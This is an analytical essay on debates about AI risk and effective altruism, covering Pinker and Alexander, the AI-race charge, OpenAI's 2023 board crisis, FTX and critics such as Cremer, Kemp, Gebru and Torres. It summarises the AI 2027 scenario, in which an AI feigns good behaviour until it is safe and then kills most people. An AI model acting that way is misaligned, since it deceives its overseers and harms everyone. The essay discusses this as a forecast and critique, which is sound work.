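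Evidence that people help each other in disasters doesn't disprove an apocalyptic residual. If all but one person in a million behaved admirably in a crisis, 8,000 people still wouldn't, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence also does little to answer the race model, because people who would rescue a stranger from a flooded house still compete for customers at work. Helping is also easier in a flood than in a pandemic, when the neighbour who comes to help may be carrying the disease.

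The research is stronger evidence against the remedies than against the warnings. If the public copes with bad news better than officials expect, then keeping dangers secret to prevent panic is usually a mistake, and so is an emergency plan that treats citizens mainly as a threat. Bostrom's panopticon needs both a public frightened enough to accept the neck tags and a staff calm enough never to abuse them. The response to Hurricane Katrina suggests that the public might stay calm while the staff panic.

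### Whether the distrust extends to the distrustful

On paper, these warnings also apply to the people who give them. The unilateralist's curse is about altruists, and the race model applies to careful teams as well as careless ones. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution has left people prone to believe that they should take power for everyone's good, and that anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their own reasoning, however sound it seems.

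Their actions have been less consistent. The founders of Anthropic thought AI might be catastrophic and then started another company to build it. In the simplest version of the race model, adding a team increases the danger. They would answer that a careful team can set standards that others follow, and the model can't be used to test this because every team in it has the same enmity. But a team that cares less about winning than its rivals has to accept losing, and few companies are willing to. Nielsen observes that the early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several very power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

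Nielsen is also uneasy that effective altruists, accelerationists and AI pessimists all answer nearly every danger from technology with more technology, and that each answer moves power towards the people who understand it. He doesn't accuse them of planning this, and he counts his own ideas among the examples.

Surveillance would also have to be run by people who might abuse it. If Bostrom is right that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation, a monitoring service with a million staff would on average employ at least one of them unless its screening were very good. It would employ far more people with ordinary weaknesses, such as a grudge against a former husband or a wish to see their party stay in office. He proposes that software and human supervisors should watch the officers, but somebody would have to choose the supervisors. Constitutions usually address this problem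 by dividing control among bodies that don't trust one another, but it is unclear which bodies could check a world authority strong enough to overrule every government.

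## Three meanings of naive

Critics who call these communities naive can mean three unrelated things, and one charge can be true without the others. Some think that people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence itself. Others think these people misunderstand politics and money, and so helped to build the technology they feared. Still others object to effective altruism's habit of treating ethics as arithmetic.

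### What intelligence is

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates reward zingers more than truth, and made his case in writing instead. Alexander answered on his blog, and Pinker replied in November with a much longer essay.

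Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published as a story in April 2025. In its darker ending, a superintelligent AI behaves well until it looks safe, cures most diseases and covers the prairies with factories. Then it kills nearly everyone with engineered viruses because people are in its way. Pinker's November 2026 essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with this passage and notes that 2027 is only weeks away. But 2027 was the year the forecasters thought AI was most likely to overtake people, and in the story the killing happens in 2030.

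Pinker's main argument is that people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, and extend a line from animals to dull people to clever people to something godlike. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to book a train ticket. He also thinks that any such system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, however well it thinks.

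Alexander replies that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in that sense, that GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human level. He adds that Pinker accepts a general factor of intelligence in humans, known as *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Alexander also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. To mock the idea that a quantity with several components can't be compared, he cites a joke paper from 2017 which argued that machines can never be larger than humans, since every object is big in some ways and small in others.

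The joke works against the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, but the statistics prove less than Alexander suggests. Suppose each new model gains ten points on a mathematics test and one point on a test of laboratory judgement, and a human expert scores 100 on both. The models' two scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between models. But if the models start from zero, they match the expert in mathematics after ten generations and in laboratory judgement after 100.

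AI progress has been lopsided. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same issue calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Alexander accepts that AI is uneven but says that with enough improvement it will pass people even at the things it does worst. That seems right, but it leaves the timing open, and many of the warnings are about the next few years.

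### How the sceptics' forecasts fared

Pinker and Alexander had argued about this before, in a long 2022 exchange about GPT-3 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. Aaronson recalled that he and Alexander were more struck by the program's abilities, and Pinker and the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter by its blunders. Hofstadter was nevertheless terrified of what such systems would become.

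Alexander predicted that each larger GPT would avoid the mistakes that Marcus had found in the one before. Pinker wrote that this might happen, "though I doubt it", since he thought the programs had no model of the world. Marcus had found, for example, that an earlier model failed to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this, and Alexander pointed out in his reply to Pinker that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

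Alexander also made a bet with a reader about AI-generated images, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In June 2022 image generators drew the right objects but confused the relationships between them. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The reader thought that fixing this would take something close to full human understanding. Alexander bet $100 that within three years an AI would get at least three of five such prompts right, with ten tries at each.

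| Date | Image generator | Prompts it got right, out of five | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 (Alexander claimed 3) | Staff at Surge, a data-labelling firm |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | The writer Gwern, the bet's agreed referee |

Alexander won the bet, but he had declared victory almost three years too early. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) were also hasty. They put the chance of a win during 2023 at 90%, but no model won that year.

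In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that this showed general mastery. He argued that companies can train a model on prompts that have been public for years. When he asked GPT-4o for new scenes, such as a five-legged dog beside a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In a later comment on Astral Codex Ten, he said his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. He has a point about the method, since companies later trained models specifically to reason instead of relying on size alone. But readers who took the sceptics to mean that AI would stay unimpressive got a much worse forecast than readers who believed Alexander.

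The stronger part of Pinker's argument concerns experiments. A thousand copies of a brilliant biologist can't make cells that take three weeks to grow do it in an hour. They could run more cultures at once and waste fewer, which would speed up research a good deal without making it instant. Having to wait for experiments makes the sudden takeovers in some stories less likely, but it barely changes the likelihood of slower ones.

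*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Pinker also sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as some insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. The piece is a satire, but it identifies the unresolved disagreement. In *AI 2027*, the machine waits until it has its own factories, and people let it build them. Whether real people would do so is a question about politics and business, which the definition of intelligence won't settle. The two men also agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins notes that both want AI regulated and neither wants it banned now, though Alexander would support a lasting ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research fails.

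### Whether people who feared AI sped it up

A different accusation is that the people who worried most about AI helped to start the race to build it. IT之家 called it ironic that many of those driving the race came from the group that had warned about it. An October 2026 leader in The Economist, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, argued that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would be in charge. It said that by creating more laboratories, and so more competition, they "probably accelerated" AI.

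Ben Landau-Taylor had made a fuller version of the case in his January 2025 Palladium essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argued that the main practical effect of people worried about AI had been to speed up what they feared, and that their sense of urgency keeps pushing them into plans likely to make their own position worse.

The history gives this charge a good deal of support. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through Yudkowsky's circle in 2010, and Jaan Tallinn also invested. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, but he was in a position to know.

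Money mattered less than ideas and people. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, whereas Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and larger sums followed. But Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he left to start Anthropic. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way to train an AI on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They meant it as a step towards making AI do what people want, and OpenAI also used it to turn a program that only continued a text into ChatGPT, which could answer questions.

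Defenders say that all this would have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and had built their own chatbots before ChatGPT came out. Christiano has argued that other people would soon have found ways to make language models useful, and that his work did more good than harm. The defence is weaker for the timing of the race. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a rush. OpenAI set off the rush by releasing ChatGPT that November, even if one was coming sooner or later, and Google hurried out a rival within months.

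Anna and Ben agreed on a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ben thinks ten more years of research would cut the risk to 2%, so each year of delay would lower it by 0.8 percentage points on average. Anna thinks the risk would rise to 15% if the careful companies dropped out, so having them in the race lowers it by five points. On those figures, founding the careful companies was worthwhile unless it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about six years. But Anna's estimate applies to a race that already exists. If the careful companies helped to create the race, or drew careless rivals into it, their benefit is smaller and could be negative.

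### What insiders have achieved

The best evidence for working inside the companies comes from 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long campaigned about AI risk, called it the most important open letter in years, but stressed that the signatories were asking for preparations, not an immediate change of speed. Dario Amodei's essay in September went further and proposed a coordinated slowdown. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei's reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and the prospect of AI improving itself without human help.

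Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* is harsher, arguing that alarmed AI staff want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people debate how to build it and never whether to. The July letter and Amodei's essay are evidence against the claim that these people don't want AI slowed. But they fit the complaint that employees who predict a disaster keep working for the companies that might cause it.

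Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build something that could destroy the human race. According to Noahpinion, Barack Obama was soon urging Democrats to focus on the danger, and Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. That was more public attention than insiders had won in a decade. But people listened because of the job Coxon had just given up, so the episode supports both leaving the labs and working inside them.

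Christiano, by contrast, has become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, and is joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

Three kinds of evidence could settle more of this. Historians could compare how far companies without safety-minded founders lagged at each step, which would roughly limit how much the safety-minded companies could have sped up AI. Researchers could check whether rivals adopted safety methods from Anthropic and OpenAI, and whether academics could have developed those methods without a frontier model. The most telling test is whether a company gives up money or its lead because its own staff found a danger. OpenAI passed a small version of this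 test on September 28, when it scrapped a planned release after the model looked too dangerous in testing. The Economist's leader counts this in favour of those who warned. But slowing a release doesn't necessarily slow research, and an AI company with no ties to effective altruism might have done the same to protect its reputation.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for jobs Microsoft was offering. Altman returned in five days, and Toner and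 McCauley lost their seats.

Many people took this as proof that effective altruists had tried to wreck a company because they feared its product. When Toner resigned, she said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. In a 2024 podcast she gave examples of the lack of candour, including that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. A review by the law firm WilmerHale also found that neither product safety nor the pace of development was behind the decision. It blamed a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him.

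The episode is therefore poor evidence that fear of AI makes people reckless. Candour and safety were partly connected, because Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and a board needs accurate information to oversee them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and then regretted it. He left in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority safety should get, according to Fortune (2026).

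Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is better evidence of political naivety. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and apparently thought that was enough. They gave staff and investors almost no explanation, although many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and could offer everyone a new job. Open Philanthropy had once paid for a seat on the board, but when the board used its power against the chief executive, it couldn't keep him out.

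### Learning politics

Some people in the AI safety community accept that it has been politically clumsy. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk posted on the EA Forum, Ngo (2025) called on his colleagues to study society and politics as well as machine learning. Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI governance at OpenAI, sorts his colleagues partly by whether they fear anarchy or the concentration of power. In his experience, people close to government mostly fear anarchy.

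The replies showed how hard it is to follow Ngo's advice to think harder about politics, since much of the discussion was about a statistic that readers couldn't agree on. Ngo had used economic growth to compare the United States, where GDP grew by 55% between 2000 and 2022, with Europe, where it grew by 35%. The most popular reply pointed out that the American population grew by about 20% and the European Union's by about 5%, which makes growth per person about 29% in both (1.55/1.20 and 1.35/1.05). Another reader cited reports that output per hour had grown faster in America, but that Europeans had offset this by catching up in employment.

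Another reader worried that Ngo's planned cash prizes for research on these questions would mostly pay people to agree with him. Ngo called this a fair complaint and said it was roughly why he hadn't launched them. He and several readers also disagreed about whether the American left would come to worry about AI concentrating power, and two of the readers said that left-wing critics of big technology companies already do. A movement drawn mostly from mathematics, philosophy and software may need political allies who know such things first-hand more than it needs better theories of politics.

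### Arguments that end in intolerable places

The Economist's leader also attacks the way effective altruists reason about ethics. It holds that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake, and complains that effective altruists seem to enjoy such conclusions instead of looking for the mistake. One of its examples is the view that trillions of people with lives barely worth living would be better than billions with good ones.

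A world of 10 billion happy people with a welfare of 100 each has a total welfare of 1 trillion, while a world of 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each has a total of 10 trillion. If more total welfare is always better, the second world is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of his career trying to avoid it.

Ranking worlds by average welfare instead of total welfare, the obvious fix, also leads to a conclusion most people find intolerable. If everyone alive is in agony at −100, creating more people in agony at −90 improves the world, because it raises the average. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no way of ranking populations satisfies all of a small set of conditions that each look obviously right. The Economist's rule is logically sound, but applying it here means rejecting every available theory without finding the faulty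 step in any of them.

People have also been wrong about what is intolerable. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham concluded from utilitarian premises that the law should not punish sex between men, but he never dared to publish the argument. A better rule is to keep thinking about a shocking conclusion but not act on it until the case is very strong, especially if acting on it would hurt someone.

In 2023 Pinker made a related complaint, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that AI-risk circles and parts of the rationalist and EA communities shared a bad habit of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". Long chains of reasoning do weaken quickly. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only 33% likely. That should lower confidence in the conclusion, though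 a 33% chance of extinction would still be an emergency. The calculation also covers only one chain, and a disaster that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them.

### Counting lives

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, criticized the movement's most respected work in a 2024 Wired essay, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. He argued that aid can do harm as well as good, and that charity evaluators advertise the lives saved per dollar but say far too little about the people aid may leave worse off. He also thinks donors who say they saved a life claim credit for a long chain of work by other people, many of them poor.

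GiveWell's detailed reviews do discuss possible harms, but its headline figures give a single cost per life, and few donors read further. Wenar is right that this makes aid look simpler than it is. But the harms would have to be large to undermine the case for donating. Even if donations saved only a fifth of the 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates, each life would cost about $38,000 to save, far less than the $7 million the US government is willing to spend.

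The estimate for mosquito nets also rests on randomised trials in Africa. Villages given insecticide-treated nets had about 17% fewer child deaths than villages without them, which is about five or six lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected. The trials measured deaths from any cause, so they would have picked up many of the hidden harms that Wenar worries about, though not damage to local politics. No similar trials exist for AI safety or the far future. The record in global health is a good reply to people who say that quantifying good deeds is foolish in itself, but it doesn't help defend calculations about the far future.

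### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Critics have one case in which the philosophy may have done enormous damage, that of Bankman-Fried. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away than by working for a charity. He became a trader, then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2022 set up the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund committed more than $100 million in a few months, much of it to longtermist causes. FTX collapsed that November, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

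Effective altruism has a respectable argument for taking big risks with money. A second million dollars changes a person's life much less than the first, so it is foolish to bet one million for a slightly better than even chance of two. But someone who will spend everything on mosquito nets can save almost as many lives with the second million as with the first, so they should be much more willing to bet. Bankman-Fried applied this reasoning even to the survival of the world. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to keep playing. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 worlds (1.02^10), but the chance that anything is left is about one in 840.

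That argument justifies gambling with your own money, but gambling with other people's also requires believing that rules against stealing can be broken when the expected gains outweigh the losses. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm and had also been involved in effective altruism, testified that he believed something like this. She said he thought attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work.

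The movement's leading figures had rejected this reasoning before FTX fell, so they did not invent their objection afterwards as an excuse. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed integrity among its guiding principles in 2017. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, says that calculations justifying harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. In September 2022 Karnofsky published a post warning that maximising anything is perilous and that effective altruism only works when people temper it with ordinary decency. Some of these rules rest on the prediction that breaking them backfires, which makes them weaker than absolute rules. A critic can fairly say that people who refrain from stealing because it usually backfires need watching when they think it won't.

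It is harder to say whether the philosophy made the fraud more likely. Bankman-Fried complicated the question after the collapse by telling a Vox journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Other cryptocurrency founders committed huge frauds in the same period with no moral theory, and thousands of people have taken the Giving What We Can pledge without committing fraud. Expected-value reasoning is therefore neither necessary for fraud nor close to sufficient, but it can help a clever person excuse fraud in unusually flattering terms.

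The leaders' judgement of Bankman-Fried is easier to fault than their principles. Several of his early colleagues at the trading firm quit in 2018 over how he ran it. Time reported in 2023 that they had warned prominent effective altruists, including MacAskill, about his recklessness and dishonest dealing, years before outsiders knew that deposits were missing. The movement had no formal membership to expel him from, but its leaders could have refused his money and kept their names off his fund.

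## Who speaks for humanity: critics from AI ethics and existential-risk studies

Wenar and The Economist object to how effective altruists reason, while other critics care more about who is doing the reasoning. They say a small group, mostly at a few rich universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, has decided what counts as a danger to humanity and which harms can wait. Some of these critics study existential risk themselves. Others work in AI ethics, which studies harms AI systems already cause, such as when a hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care.

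### The techno-utopian approach

The best-known critique from inside the field came from Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. In the version they published as a book chapter in 2024, they argue that one set of ideas, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

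- Transhumanism: people should use technology to become something better than human.
- Total utilitarianism: the more happiness there is in total, the better, whoever has it.
- Strong longtermism: the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He took that development to mean reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. On this definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never progressed much beyond today's technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone.

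Toby Ord's later definition, a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", avoids this by leaving "potential" open. He proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what it should become. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. People can agree that extinction is bad without having such an idea, but it is harder to agree on whether a world without further technological progress is a disaster.

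Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

Cremer and Kemp accept that unusual people can still be right. Epidemiologists are unrepresentative too, and nobody chooses them by lottery. But estimating a risk is different from deciding whether it is worth taking. An epidemiologist can estimate how many lives closing the schools would save, but parents have just as much right to a view on whether to close them. The objection is strongest when a small group's values are hidden inside an apparently factual estimate. It is weaker against a case for AI safety that counts only people now alive, such as Shulman and Thornley's, which doesn't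 depend on any of the three beliefs.

### Objections to the methods

Most books on existential risk list hazards, such as engineered viruses, AI, nuclear war and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Researchers in climate science and disaster planning also ask how exposed people are, how well they could cope and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This looks fairly safe on its own, but if a nuclear war stopped the spraying, decades of warming that the particles had masked could arrive quickly.

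They would therefore replace the question "Is this an existential risk?" with "How much does this add to the overall risk, and by what routes?" They suspect that the usual question gives AI too much weight, because it is easier to tell a complete story in which a machine kills everyone than one in which climate change, failed harvests and war combine to do so. That criticism was good in 2021 but is somewhat weaker since the July 2026 break-in, which gave AI researchers a real event to study, though the later steps of the takeover story still rest on argument.

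Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop a useful technology. If that were true, the best option would be to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. They ask why steering the world's research in this way should be easier than a ban, and point to the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed that research. One answer is that a ban needs every capable country to agree, while a single donor can pay for a vaccine. The accusation is also out of date, because Elmore, Tegmark and others now campaign for the bans that Cremer and Kemp said the field rarely considered.

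Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the study of existential risk could cause a catastrophe. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. Cremer and Kemp think a threat of extinction would be an even better excuse for taking power, and they cite the surveillance tags that Bostrom imagined people wearing around their necks as an example of an idea that scholars might hand a would-be dictator.

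### What they propose

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the question of what makes the future good. They also propose recruiting people with different values and backgrounds, and putting policies to citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate before voting.

Cremer and Kemp argue partly that diverse groups make better judgements. In the standard example, nine people vote, and each is 60% likely to be right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If they all read the same forum and copy its view, they are right only 60% of the time. But if each is only 40% likely to be right, the independent majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than any one member. So diversity helps only if people have some grasp of the subject,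 which is one reason to let an assembly hear evidence first. Cremer and Kemp also rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which they take to show that diverse problem-solvers beat able but similar ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem proves much less than its admirers think.

One reader complained that Cremer and Kemp's paper ignored the fact that future people can't attend an assembly. This is a gap if future people count, although they don't get a vote when a few philosophers decide either. Some of the people who fear AI most now accept part of the proposal, since the 2025 statement against superintelligence made public support a condition for building it.

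### What happened when they circulated the paper

In her post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer calls writing the paper the most emotionally draining work she and her co-author had done. They wrote 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend effective altruist funders. Cremer says she and her co-author lost friends, collaborators and mentors, but admits they didn't know whether the fears about money were justified.

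The funders replied within days. MacAskill apologised for the distress and offered to pay for more criticism of this kind. A reply from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted its anger did not speak for it. Other readers criticised the paper itself. The most detailed critic said that it covered too much and that it rejected the case for developing protective technology first without discussing the arguments people had made for it. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, and that nobody judged the field's standard works as strictly.

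The account comes from one side, but nobody in the early replies disputed that the warnings had happened. The funders' replies don't fully answer it. When a few donors [support most of a field](#), a young researcher who has been told that a paper will lose her institute its grants may drop it, even if no donor has made a threat and the institute's donor would have welcomed the paper.

### The TESCREAL thesis

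Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials, lie behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gebru is a computer scientist whom Google pushed out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They trace the values of these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the same prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

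The table uses the definitions in Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile essay, and adds the best-known historical link for each.

| Ideology | Central belief | Link to eugenics |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves | Direct: the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was soon afterwards president of Britain's Eugenics Society |
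| Extropianism | People should settle space and create many new kinds of mind | Through transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | People will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | Through people active in extropian circles, including Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism | Through shared ideas and members |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Through Yudkowsky, its founder |
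| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | None in its origins, which lie in Singer's essay and charity evaluation |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | Partly through Bostrom, but also from Parfit, who came from academic ethics |

Showing that one movement descends from another requires evidence of people, institutions or texts that carried ideas between them, because two movements can resemble each other simply by both caring about intelligence. There is good evidence of descent for transhumanism, and Bostrom himself has named Huxley as a forerunner. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would arrive long before this mattered. In a 1996 email to an extropian mailing list, he had called Black people less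 intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, and an Oxford investigation concluded that he was not a racist.

The evidence is weaker further down the list. A donor who read Singer and buys mosquito nets has inherited no ideas from Huxley. Treating intellectual ancestry as guilt also faces a historical objection. John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society, and Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation. Few people think their involvement in eugenics discredits Keynesian economics or the statistics that AI ethics researchers use to detect discrimination.

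Gebru and Torres could reply that they are describing attitudes people hold now and using history to explain them. That argument is better, but it needs different evidence, such as a comparison of AGI researchers' attitudes with those of other computer scientists. A few notorious documents can show that the prejudice exists in the movement, but not that it is widespread or more common there than elsewhere.

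Brennan's objections are mostly logical. The label "TESCREAList" covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan grants that they share assumptions outsiders find strange, such as the belief that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats sharing a belief in elections. Someone can accept one of these ideas without the others, though Torres often writes as if they were inseparable. Brennan also points out that philosophers use repugnant thought experiments to test their theories and rarely as instructions.

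The TESCREAL label helps explain where some of Silicon Valley's ideas came from, but it is a bad guide to what any one person thinks about AI. It can also hide agreement. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested for safety, instead of AGI, and many people who fear extinction from AI want much the same.

### How the AI safety community makes knowledge

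Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's everyday habits rather than its intellectual origins. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines the community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as parts of an epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which a group decides what it knows.

Career advice, online forums, forecasting and funding could reinforce one another. A student might take advice from 80,000 Hours, learn the vocabulary on LessWrong and write a forecast. Other forum members might then cite the forecast, and a funder who reads the forum might pay for the next one. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people with overlapping interests in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one community with shared methods and commitments and overlapping funders, and that its members have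 carried its ideas into companies, universities and governments.

A study of this kind can explain how a belief spreads but can't show that it is false. Physicists also have their own jargon, circulate papers before review and depend on a few funders. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study parallel communities, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. They also chose to study places where effective altruists are especially active, so we learn less about safety researchers who never visit the forums.

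Prizes are a good test of openness, because a closed community would be unlikely to pay people to contradict it. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk awarded one of its prizes to Bates, who gave a low estimate of the danger. So the community rewards dissent about how likely an AI takeover is. It seems less used to hearing that takeover is the wrong question, which was closer to Cremer and Kemp's complaint.

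Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, these researchers avoided some of academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is having strangers check your work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and was judged by one person, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with outside checks is unlikely to be above 28%.

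### Two fields that rarely write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They labelled each author as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, and looked at who had co-authored papers with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp.

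The 83.1% figure appears to leave out the mixed group, which made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three numbers fit together exactly if the count excludes mixed authors. For every 100 partnerships between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 partnerships, or 83.1%, would be within one camp. Specialists do tend to work within their own camp, since random pairing would put only about half of their partnerships there. But it doesn't follow that four in five of all collaborations are within one camp.

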